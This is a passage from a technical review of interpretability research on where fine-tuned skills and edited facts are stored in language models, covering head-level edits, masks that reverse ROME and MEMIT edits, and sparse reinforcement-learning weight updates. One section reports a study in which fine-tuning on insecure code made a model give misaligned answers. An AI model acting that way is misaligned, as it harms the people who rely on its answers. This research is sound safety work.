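A direct test would be to teach a model new facts by fine-tuning, use grafting to find which layers' updates are enough to produce each fact, and then edit each fact at those layers and at others. If edits worked equally well at all of them, the negative result would apply to parameter updates as well as activations. It would be worth including the relearning test, where the choice of location made a large difference.

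## Whether a successful edit shows where behaviour is stored

Hase and colleagues warned that an edit that changes a behaviour might have worked just as well elsewhere in the model. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a case where an edit at the proposed location works about as well as any edit could, yet gives no evidence that the behaviour is stored there.

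The usual argument from editing has four steps. The researcher uses a rule of thumb to pick a candidate location, records the model's activations there, then changes those activations and has the model answer again. If the answers change as expected, the researcher counts this as support for the location. None of these steps requires trying the same edit elsewhere.

### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

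Wang and Veitch repeated an earlier experiment called Inference-Time Intervention, which made a model more truthful by editing a few of its attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads across 32 layers, and questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers.

For each head, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from the head's output whether the answer it had just processed was true. They chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The simple edit then adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output for every word the model writes:

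edited output = output + α × σ × u

Here u is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, σ is how much the output normally varies in that direction, and α sets the strength. Other language models scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Wang and Veitch multiplied the two scores because a model can avoid all falsehoods by declining to answer.

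This edit worked much better on the chosen heads than on 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing many of the random sets hardly changed the model's truthfulness. Most researchers would take this as strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

But the probe and the edit use the same activations. If a head's outputs for true and false answers barely differ, its probe will be inaccurate and its u will be mostly noise. The random heads may have failed because their edits were bad, so a fair comparison needs the best possible edit for each place.

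### Building the best edit for a given place

To find the best edit, Wang and Veitch trained it on 6,560 pairs of a true and a false answer to the same question. Write P for the probability of an answer after the edit and P₀ for its probability before:

margin = log(P(true) / P₀(true)) − log(P(false) / P₀(false))

loss = (margin − 1/(2τ))²

The loss is smallest when the margin is exactly 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which means making the true answer about 150 times more likely, relative to the false one, than it was before training. Overshooting the target increases the loss, and this limit helps keep the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

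The edit itself is a rank-one LoRA update to the matrix W that carries the heads' outputs into the residual stream. Let o be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one list. An ordinary rank-one update would add (a · o) × b to the stream, where a and b are trained vectors, but b would then have no clear connection to particular heads. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced b with W × b, which splits into one part per head:

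addition to the stream = (a · o) × Σ W(h) b(h)

The sum is over the heads h in the layer. Each b(h) does the same job as the fixed vector in the simple edit, and a · o is a single number that sets its strength for the current text. To confine the edit to chosen heads, they set b(h) to zero for all other heads and trained the remaining vectors.

This confines the edit only partly, because a still applies to the output of every head in the layer. Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs 3 and 1, a is (0.5, 0) and b is (0, 2). The edit's strength is 0.5 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 1.5, so it adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the second head's output. This counts as an edit to the second head, even though its strength depends entirely on the first. In Alpaca-7B, editing a single head means training 128 numbers in b and 4,096 in a.

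### Random heads work too

For comparison, Wang and Veitch trained the same kind of update on all the heads. This made the model almost perfectly truthful and informative, far more so than the simple edit did. They call this aligning the full model, although it changes only the attention output matrices.

The optimised edit at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as this. In many cases it did about as well at 16 random heads too, including random sets that had looked useless with the simple edit. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly sampled heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the full version, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

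If those 24 heads are typical, around 200 heads in the model could each produce the behaviour alone. The choice of head still matters somewhat, since the other 19 fell short. But a successful edit at one of these heads can't show that truthfulness is located there, because the same evidence would support the same claim about many others.

The result resembles Xu and Zhang's success in training randomly chosen parameters with high learning rates. Wang and Veitch likewise used a learning rate 20 times as high when training one head as when training all of them. Alpaca-7B probably also encoded many of the true answers already, so an edit at any of many places was enough to elicit them.

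Wang and Veitch claim more generally that a successful edit doesn't by itself show where a behaviour is stored, and one clear counterexample is enough to establish this. A study of one model and one behaviour can't show that edits are always poor evidence.

### When chosen heads beat random ones

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They chose heads through a short round of training, in which they multiplied every number in every head's output by its own adjustable factor and trained these factors on the task, with a penalty that kept most of them small. They selected the 3% of heads whose factors changed most and discarded the factors. They then trained a separate fixed vector for each selected head and added it to that head's output.

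They tested Gemma 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on three tasks, with at most 500 training examples each. Besides TruthfulQA, these were MQuAKE, where the model has to reason from an altered fact in the prompt, and CLUTRR, which asks about family relationships. They also trained vectors for the same number of random heads. Averaged over the three models, the accuracies were:

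| | Untuned model | Random heads | Chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 29.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| MQuAKE | 22.5 | 68.1 | 73.0 |
| CLUTRR | 63.2 | 88.2 | 88.7 |

The chosen heads did better overall, by 73.4 to 69.4, and in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The exception was CLUTRR in the larger Llama model, where random heads scored a point higher. Random heads still achieved 89% of the average improvement over the untuned models, so most of the improvement did not depend on location.

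Those few points do seem to depend on the task. When Yin and colleagues trained TruthfulQA vectors on heads selected for another task, accuracy fell by up to 10 points, and in the larger Llama model it was sometimes lower than with random heads. Using heads selected for the same task also mattered for MQuAKE, but not for CLUTRR. If the selection had only found heads that are easy to train, heads selected for one task should have worked about as well for another.

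The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yin and colleagues compared chosen heads with random heads on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which tests whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. Wang and Veitch mainly scored the answers the model wrote. When they also used multiple choice, their probe-selected heads did slightly better than random heads, even with the optimised edit. A model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still write something else, so the chosen heads may matter more for ranking given answers than for what the model writes. Yin and colleagues also tested written answers, but in that test they compared their method with other ways of training, not with random heads.

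The edits also differed. LoFiT gives each head a vector that is the same for every text. Wang and Veitch's edit can vary its strength using everything the layer's heads have computed, so it can more easily make up for a poor location. Perhaps, in general, the more freedom an edit has, the less its success reveals about the edited location.

### Controls for edit-based evidence

The obvious control is to edit random locations, optimising each edit separately with as many adjustable parameters and as much tuning as the edit at the proposed location. Guo and colleagues came close to this when they used random selections of the same size as the proposed one.

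An experiment should also compare the chosen set with many random sets matched to it. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) used 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, and 250 for two of its comparisons. A chosen set that was no better than random would beat all 20 sets about once in 21 tries, but all 250 only once in 251. The sampling method also affects the comparison. Yin and colleagues found that taking equally many heads from every layer gave worse results than sampling from the whole model, so using those sets for comparison would have made their chosen heads look better.

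Such controls can change conclusions. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) compared edits chosen to stop a model from repeating itself endlessly with five matched random edits. In some models the chosen edit reduced the loops more than all five random edits did, while in others its effect fell within their range. In the paper, the selection method only proposes candidates, and the selected units count as special only where they beat the controls.

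Even an edit that beats every control may work by putting the model in a state it never normally reaches. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes between controlling an answer and changing a value that the model computes with. Showing the second requires checking that later steps use the edited value as the hypothesis predicts. In the paper's experiments, a single insertion, at the last token, of the residual stream from a prompt that leads to the right answer had less than 2% of the effect of intervening at every layer. The successful edits therefore did something other than restore the model's normal state.

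*LACUNA* argues that checking a location with a second localisation method is circular, since two methods can agree and both be wrong. A successful graft is less likely to mislead than a successful trained edit, because the experimenter can't adjust the fine-tuned values to make the chosen location work.

### One mask that reverses many edits

If an edit can succeed in a place that didn't store the old fact, the old fact may still be in the model afterwards. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for it in models edited with ROME and MEMIT. They trained a mask of zeros and ones over the edited weight matrix, which deletes the weights marked zero and keeps the rest at their edited values. This differs from undoing the edit, because the deleted weights don't return to their pre-edit values.

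They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix, so that it could not be tailored to a single fact. Training penalised the mask if the old answer was less than about 20 times as likely as the new one, if the mask deleted more than 10% of the weights, or if it moved the model's predictions away from those of the original model. They then tested the mask on other edits. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once and trained the mask on only the last of the edited layers.

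| GPT-2 XL | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Weights deleted in the masked layer | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Old answer preferred, before masking | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| Old answer preferred, training edits | 83% | 82% |
| Old answer preferred, unseen edits | 82% | 74% |
| Top prediction matches the original model, unseen edits | 77% | 78% |

The results in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B were similar, with 68% to 79% of unseen edits reversed. The ROME mask also reversed edits to kinds of fact it had not been trained on, 77% of them in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama.

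Next, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits. The share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%. They concluded that the edits depend on a common mechanism that is hard to bypass.

Holmov and colleagues argue that an edit keeps the old fact from reaching the output, without erasing it, by causing what they call overattention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score rose from 0.13 to 4.55, about 35 times its normal size. Later attention layers then contributed much more to the new answer, while the contributions of later MLP layers followed roughly the same pattern for old and new facts. The mask removed most of the extra attention contribution.

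The name may be misleading, because they measured how much the attention layers add to the answer's score. This contribution would also rise if the heads attended to the subject as before but copied a stronger signal from it. Either way, the edit would override the old fact.

### Was the old fact there, or did the mask put it back?

The mask was trained to restore the old answers, so the mask itself may have supplied them. The second MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million entries, and the choice of which million to delete can encode a lot of learned information. Zhao and colleagues taught RoBERTa whole tasks only by choosing which weights to delete.

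The unseen edits make this unlikely to be the full explanation. The mask can't learn from other people's mother tongues that one particular actress spoke French, though it might learn from its training edits that most answers about someone's mother tongue are European languages. It restored hundreds of facts it was never trained on, so most of that information must have survived elsewhere in the edited model.

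A cruder experiment by Holmov and colleagues avoids the objection because it used no training and none of the old answers. They deleted the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most, and the old answer became the more likely one in over 90% of cases.

The trained mask may not have found the weights that hold the edit. Only 18% of the weights it deleted were among those with large changes, and the average change at the deleted positions was a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. So the mask mostly deleted pre-trained values that ROME had barely changed. It may work by creating a new effect that cancels the edit, much as setting c to −2 in the toy model cancels a and b.

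The drop from 98% to 38% has a similar weakness. The mask had been trained to favour old answers over new ones after ROME edits, so we would expect new ROME edits to work less well while it is active. A random mask that deletes the same number of weights would be a useful comparison. More than a third of the edits still succeeded, so the mechanism isn't strictly necessary. And since all the edits were made with ROME, what they have in common may be due more to ROME than to how models store facts.

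More recent work recovers an edited model's old answers without changing any weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a prefix of 16 vectors to put before the question. Across three models and five editing methods, this restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of facts not used to train the prefix. A prefix of ordinary text restored 49%.

This confirms that a model with edited weights can still give the old answer. But Baser and colleagues also found that training such prefixes for unedited models improved their recall of facts by 54% relative to ordinary prompting. The prefix therefore works partly by helping a model recall facts in general, so the recovery rate doesn't measure how well an edit hid the old facts. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) traces those facts more specifically to certain attention heads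 in later layers, which can bring back the original answer when the prompt changes.

The old fact's survival matters when judging where it was stored. If an edit at one layer overrides a fact that is still present elsewhere, the edit's success is not evidence that the fact was stored at that layer.

### How edits fare under later fine-tuning

Another way to study what an edit has done is to train the model further and see what remains. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, did this in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. Most of the training data consisted of common-sense questions unrelated to the edits. The edits usually became weaker, but by very different amounts. These are the success rates for 100 MEMIT edits on zsRE, a question-answering dataset where the model must actually produce the new answer:

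| | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-J | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |

A few edits began to work only after the fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can interfere with one another, and that removing some lets others take effect.

They also expected that training only the layers the edit hadn't changed would preserve the edit. They tested this in Llama 2 with 1,000 edits made with AlphaEdit, a method related to MEMIT but designed to disturb existing knowledge less. An edit counted as working if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

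| Layers fine-tuned | Edits still working | Score on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 4.8% |
| All | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| Only the edited layers | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| Only the other layers | 60.3% | 72.5% |

Training only the unedited layers removed almost as many edits as training the edited ones, even though it left the edited weights unchanged. Cheng and colleagues point out that each layer has to change more when fewer are trained. Training the earlier layers may also alter the key that the subject produces, so the edited matrix no longer returns the new value.

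Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in pre-training. They removed texts related to either group from the training data. After several kinds of fine-tuning, the model answered correctly for about 80% of the pre-training facts, the same share as before. It usually retained fewer of the edited facts, even though ROME had raised the probability of the new answers above 99%, far higher than for the pre-training facts. A high probability immediately after an edit is therefore a poor sign of how well the edit will last.

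They then edited layer 10 and fine-tuned only five consecutive layers at a time. Fine-tuning erased the most edits when the five layers were centred on layer 10, and fewer when they were further away. Their position made little difference to how many facts from pre-training were lost. Wen and Zhang take this to suggest that an edited fact is concentrated in one layer, while a fact from pre-training is spread over many. The edits also lasted about as well as pre-trained facts when only the layers after layer 40 were fine-tuned. This fits the explanation about keys, since those layers come long after the edit and can't change its input.

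When fine-tuning removes an edit, the old answer often doesn't return. GPT-2 XL originally completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft". ROME changed this to "Apple", and after two rounds of fine-tuning the most likely answers were "Intel", "Nokia" and "Google". Cheng and colleagues found similar cases. One model placed an engraver's work in Paris at first, in Philadelphia after an edit, and in London after fine-tuning.

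Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing old facts, which seems to contradict Holmov and colleagues. But ordinary fine-tuning does not specifically train the model to restore the old answer. It may weaken the signal for the new answer, "Apple", enough that "Apple" is no longer the top answer, while leaving enough of that signal to favour technology companies over other answers and suppress the old answer, "Microsoft". So if an old answer does not return after fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that it is gone. Recovering held-out facts with a mask or a prefix is much better evidence that they remain.

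### Edited facts and fine-tuned facts

An edited fact should be much easier to locate than a fine-tuned one. With ROME, the experimenter chooses which matrix to change, so they already know where the edit was written. They also know how much the matrix changed. Subtracting that update removes the edit exactly, whereas subtracting a fine-tuning update removes the new fact along with everything else the model learned during fine-tuning.

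Even so, the edit isn't confined to a small part of that matrix. When Holmov and colleagues removed whole neurons or whole output dimensions, they had to remove nearly all of the layer to reverse 90% of the edits. A rank-one update is mathematically very simple, but it can change every entry of the matrix a little and so involve thousands of neurons.

The size of the weight changes is also a better guide to the location of an edit than of a fine-tuned skill. Deleting the most-changed 30% of a ROME-edited matrix reversed most edits, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues found that the most-changed parameters were a poor choice of region for a fine-tuned skill. ROME makes one change for one purpose, so a large change is probably part of the edit. A large change from fine-tuning may relate to the format of the examples or do nothing useful.

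The two kinds of fact probably also differ in how much support they have in the rest of the model. ROME writes a fact in one layer, mostly for one way of asking about it. Fine-tuning on varied text can change how the model processes the subject, how it retrieves the answer and when it expects a name to follow, as with the film facts that Nief and colleagues studied. Wen and Zhang suggest that facts from pre-training last because the training texts are varied, and the same may apply to facts from fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a single layer on a single fact, the model again forgot it more easily than pre-trained facts. So the fragility may come from writing a fact in one layer with one sentence, whether by ROME or gradient descent.

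## What the pattern of weight changes shows

The simplest way to look for a fine-tuned skill is to compare the weights before and after training to see which ones changed. This requires no intervention on the model. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* and found that reinforcement learning had left most weights unchanged. Later studies found the same pattern but disagree about its cause, which affects whether the changed weights are evidence of where a skill is stored.

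### Sparse changes that are also full-rank

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it usually writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Mukherjee and colleagues also count DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, as reinforcement learning. Across seven algorithms and ten models, they found that reinforcement learning changed roughly 5% to 30% of the weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, more than 8,000 training steps changed only 14%. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

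The changes were spread across the layers. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and only the weights that rescale the residual stream barely moved. The matrix updates also had 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank.

An update can be both sparse and full-rank because rank is the number of independent rows, not the number of changed entries. For example, a three-by-three update with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) changes only three of the nine entries but has rank 3, because no row is a linear combination of the others. An update with (1, 1, 1) in every row changes all nine entries but has rank 1. Like this second update, LoRA updates usually change every entry of a matrix but have low rank.

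An update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have full rank while changing only 4,096 entries, or 0.02% of the total. If 5% of the entries change at scattered positions, the update will almost certainly have full rank, so the high rank adds little to what the sparsity already shows.

Mukherjee and colleagues also checked whether different training runs change the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. By chance, 36.7% of the weights changed in one run would also have changed in the other, but about 60% did. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the shared weights made up 59.1% of those changed in one run and 33.2% of those changed in the other, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance.

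They take this overlap as a sign that the pre-trained model has a partly transferable structure. But if the same weights tend to change whatever the model is learning, the overlap is better evidence about the model than about any particular skill.

### How much of the sparsity is rounding?

These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, a weight moves by about 0.000003 per step, so it would take about 20 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. Many training programs also keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small steps can add up, but the 16-bit copy changes only when their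 total is large enough.

The most direct test is to repeat the training with 32-bit weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor*, and the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also notes that updates to a 32-bit copy can change every weight, while training directly in 16 bits needs higher learning rates to make up for changes lost to rounding.

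*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) examines single training steps in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same 16-bit value after the step. The learning rate had the largest effect on how many weights stayed the same. Rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so reinforcement learning happens to work best with steps so small that rounding removes most of the changes.

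Rounding also complicates the counting. Mukherjee and colleagues treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. But near 0.001, neighbouring 16-bit values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight could move to a new value and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, instead used a tolerance proportional to the size of the weight. They found less sparsity under reinforcement learning, though still far more than under supervised fine-tuning:

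| Weights left unchanged | Mukherjee and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 68.5% to 96.0% | 36.3% to 91.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6% to 15% | 0.6% to 18.8% |

The two studies also examined different models, so the counting method explains only part of the difference between them.

Zhu and colleagues found that a higher learning rate removed most of the sparsity. But they argue that rounding can't fully explain the sparsity, because the training software keeps its running totals in 32 bits, where consistent small steps would eventually add up to a visible change. In their view, the pre-trained model biases training towards changing certain weights, and rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. They compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the weights that changed in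 both of two runs made up about 58% of those that changed in either, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The extra overlap disappeared when they rotated the weight matrices without changing the model's outputs.

Rounding could produce some of this overlap too. Smaller weights need smaller updates to reach a new 16-bit value, so the same small weights would tend to change in every run even if training applied equal updates to all weights. This might also be why the rescaling weights barely changed, since they are usually much larger than the matrix entries. Rotating a matrix mixes its entries and so changes which ones are small. Comparing the overlap with that of random weights of similar size would show how much of it weight size doesn't explain.

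### Training on the model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues instead attributed the pattern to training data that were close to what the model would have written anyway. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. A penalty for moving away from the original model made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The type of data therefore seems to matter more than whether the algorithm counts as reinforcement learning. But some of these models came from public releases with different training settings, so differences in learning rate could account for part of the effect.

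Miahi and Belilovsky found that per-step sparsity stayed above 98.5% even when a model trained on answers it had written up to 31 steps earlier. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a model changes so little in 31 steps that its old answers are still close to what it would write now.

The explanations are compatible. Rounding sets how far a weight must move to show a change, while the data affect how far it moves. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, explain how the model's own answers could lead to small movements. They prove a limit on each weight's expected gradient:

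|gradient| ≤ signal × √F

The signal depends on the rewards or examples. F, the weight's Fisher information, measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's own answers depend on that weight. Suppose the model has written "She drank a cup of" and gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of 50% each. If increasing the weight raises the scores of both words equally, their probabilities stay the same and this position adds nothing to F. If it raises only the score of "tea", by 1 per unit of weight, the position adds the variance of 1 and 0, which is 0.25.

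When a model writes its own text, changing a weight often affects the likely next words in similar ways. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average F per word was 16% of what it would have been if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely, and this share fell to 4% during training.

However, the limit applies to a single gradient, and with AdamW a small gradient does not necessarily produce a small step. Whether successive steps point in the same direction may matter more. In their study of optimisers, Mukherjee and colleagues compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, meaning they pointed in almost exactly the same direction, and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, meaning their directions were unrelated.

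Over 400 steps of 0.000003 each, a weight that always moves in the same direction travels 0.0012. One that moves up or down at random typically ends only about 0.00006 from where it started, roughly the distance a weight of 0.02 must move to reach a new 16-bit value. This could explain much of the contrast between the two kinds of training, but the study made the measurement for another purpose and didn't test its effect on sparsity.

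### Training only the weights that changed

If the unchanged weights don't matter, it should be possible to freeze them from the start. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by recording which weights changed in a full training run, then repeating the run from the same starting model with all the other weights frozen. Average scores were higher than in the full run, rising from 40.3 to 41.9 with DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 with PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps.

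They also argue that training only this set of weights produces nearly the same model, since 94.0% of the weights matched those of the fully trained model with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME. But most of these weights matched automatically, because neither run moved them. In PRIME, about 80% of the weights were outside the trained set, so only about half of those inside it ended up at the same value. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but many may have moved less than that during training.

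The experiment shows that changes outside the set weren't needed, but showing that the set itself is special would require a comparison with random sets. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) reports that training a random 1% of the weights did at least as well as full reinforcement learning across three models and two kinds of task. All of the random sets worked, even though they had almost no weights in common.

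Zhang and colleagues got a different result when they trained only the weights with the highest Fisher information, measured before training. The top 0.1% recovered 85% of full training's improvement in mathematics and the top 5% recovered 99%, both much more than random sets of the same size. The two studies' results differ even for sets containing 1% of the weights. The learning rate may be one reason, since Xu and Zhang found that sparse random sets need unusually high rates. In either case, several different sets of weights can support the same improvement, as with the regions in RoBERTa.

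### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

A small change in a weight affects a skill by roughly the size of the change times the slope of the skill score, the same approximation behind the gradient shortcut that Sun and colleagues used. A weight that moves by 0.0001 where the slope is 100 therefore contributes ten times as much as one that moves by 0.01 where the slope is 0.1. A map of the largest changes leaves out the slope, which is one reason why the most-changed parameters made poor grafts in RoBERTa, as did the most-changed layers in the reasoning models. Many changes too small to show in 16 bits can also add up if they all push the output in the same direction.

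The size of the weight changes is also a poor predictor of side effects. Shenfeld and colleagues tried to predict how much of an earlier task a small image classifier forgot. The total size of the weight changes accounted for 34% of the variation, while the shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task accounted for 96%. Some small weight changes caused forgetting even though some larger ones did not.

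Measuring importance before training doesn't solve the problem, because fine-tuning can change which weights matter. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested this by training only the 20% of Mistral-7B's individual weights (which they call "neurons") that seemed most important for a task. They compared importance in the original model with predicted importance after fine-tuning.

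To make the prediction, they fine-tuned the model briefly on 1% of the data, at 1% of the usual learning rate, and measured how the importance scores began to change. They then extended this trend:

predicted importance = current importance + average slope × distance

If the slope of a weight's importance is 2 at the start and 4 at the projected end of training, the average slope is 3. With a current importance of 0.1 and a distance of 0.3, the predicted importance is 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.0. The method averages the prediction over ten distances because how far training will go isn't known in advance.

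| Weights trained | Accuracy on logic | Accuracy on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random 20% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Most important before tuning | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Most important after the brief tuning | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Highest predicted importance | 98.5% | 98.8% |

On logic, choosing weights by their importance before tuning was no better than choosing at random. It helped on arithmetic, but much less than the prediction did. This fits the earlier finding that the components a task depends on shift during fine-tuning.

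The very low accuracy from training all the weights suggests that the training settings didn't suit full fine-tuning. Some of the gain may therefore come from training fewer weights. The tasks also had very short answers, often a single token. The results show which weights are useful to train, but ordinary fine-tuning may have stored the skill in different ones.

### The same data with LoRA and full fine-tuning

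The training method can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The answers didn't mention the security flaws. They trained some copies with a rank-32 LoRA and others by full fine-tuning, then asked all of them open questions unrelated to code.

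They also looked for movement along a misalignment direction, which they built from average activations much as Haseeb and Tahir had done. For each method, they measured how closely the overall change in activations lined up with this direction. They then measured how much of the weight update wrote along it, relative to a random direction. These are the results for the instruction-tuned model:

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
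|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Activation change along the direction (cosine) | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Weight update along the direction (chance = 1) | 3.68 | 1.43 |

LoRA therefore made the model somewhat misaligned and moved its activations towards the misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning did neither. The difference in behaviour remained when both methods used the same learning rate, with misalignment at 3.50% for LoRA and 0.12% for full fine-tuning. With LoRA on secure code, the weight figure was only 1.71, so LoRA alone does not explain the concentration.

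Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing tendency towards bad behaviour that also helps with the task. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn only the narrow skill. In line with this, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 LoRA to 1.3% with a rank-64 one. But the larger LoRAs also fitted the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause.

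The evidence that LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the model in opposite directions is weaker than the evidence that they produced different behaviour. The activation figures come from the same answers that were used to define the direction. On a separate set of answers, both methods moved the instruction-tuned model away from the direction, and full fine-tuning moved it further. The weight changes were not similarly concentrated along a misalignment direction built from independent data. Because this model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, a share 3.68 times chance is still less than 0.1% of the squared size of LoRA's update.

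The contrast also doesn't hold for every model or dataset. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, training with LoRA on insecure code produced few misaligned answers at any rank.

This shows that the training data alone don't determine what an update contains. It doesn't show one skill stored in two places, since the two methods led to different behaviour. The attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in three misaligned models, for example, all came from LoRA training, and full fine-tuning on the same advice might have worked through other heads. The location of a change may depend on the training method as much as on the skill. To separate these effects, one could teach a model the same skill with several methods, check that the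 resulting models behave alike, and use grafting to find which parts of each update are enough to produce the skill. If the location was the same for every method and different for other skills, it would be much better evidence about the skill than a map of the weights that changed in one run.

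## Tests in models where the location is known

Nobody knows where a skill is stored in an ordinary fine-tuned model, so researchers can't check whether a localisation method has found the right place. If grafting points to one layer and causal tracing to another, either result could be wrong, or both could be correct answers to different questions. Some researchers have therefore built models in which they partly know the location in advance, because they wrote the mechanism themselves or chose which weights training could change.

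### Compiled and grammar-trained models

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning removes a model's old abilities or only hides them. They used two kinds of small model. The first kind came from Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The researchers wrote one program to count how often the letter "a" occurs in a string, so they knew what each part of the compiled model did. They then fine-tuned the model to count "b" instead.

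For the second kind, they trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on strings from a formal grammar. It learned to count letters and find their positions, and they again fine-tuned it to count "b". They didn't know exactly where this model stored its abilities, but they controlled how often it practiced counting "b" in pre-training, making "b" the letter to count in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting examples.

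Some of the fine-tuning data also contained a shortcut. In the grammar models, these strings had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by using its old ability and adding 1:

answer = g(f(string)), where f counts "a" and g adds 1

Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper, a small change on top of an ability that stays in place. They fine-tuned a model that had rarely counted "b" on data where the shortcut always worked. After 10,000 steps, it counted "b" correctly in 100% of strings that fitted the shortcut and 0% of strings that didn't. On the strings that didn't fit, its accuracy at counting "a" had fallen from 100% to 17.5%, so judging by its answers alone, it had lost the old skill.

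To look for a wrapper, they searched for weights whose removal would bring the old skill back. Setting a weight w to zero changes the error by roughly

change in error ≈ −w × slope of the error with respect to w

They estimated how much deleting each neuron would improve the model at counting "a", then deleted the neurons with the largest expected improvement. Removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to recover the old skill when the learning rate had been low, but it made the model worse at the new task. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting "a" by over 60%.

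This search used labelled examples of the old task, so, as with the mask search on RoBERTa, choosing what to delete could itself have taught the model the task. But choosing one weight, or a few neurons in a single step, can teach it very little. The compiled model also still gave different counts for different strings after the deletion, so it hadn't just switched to giving a common answer every time.

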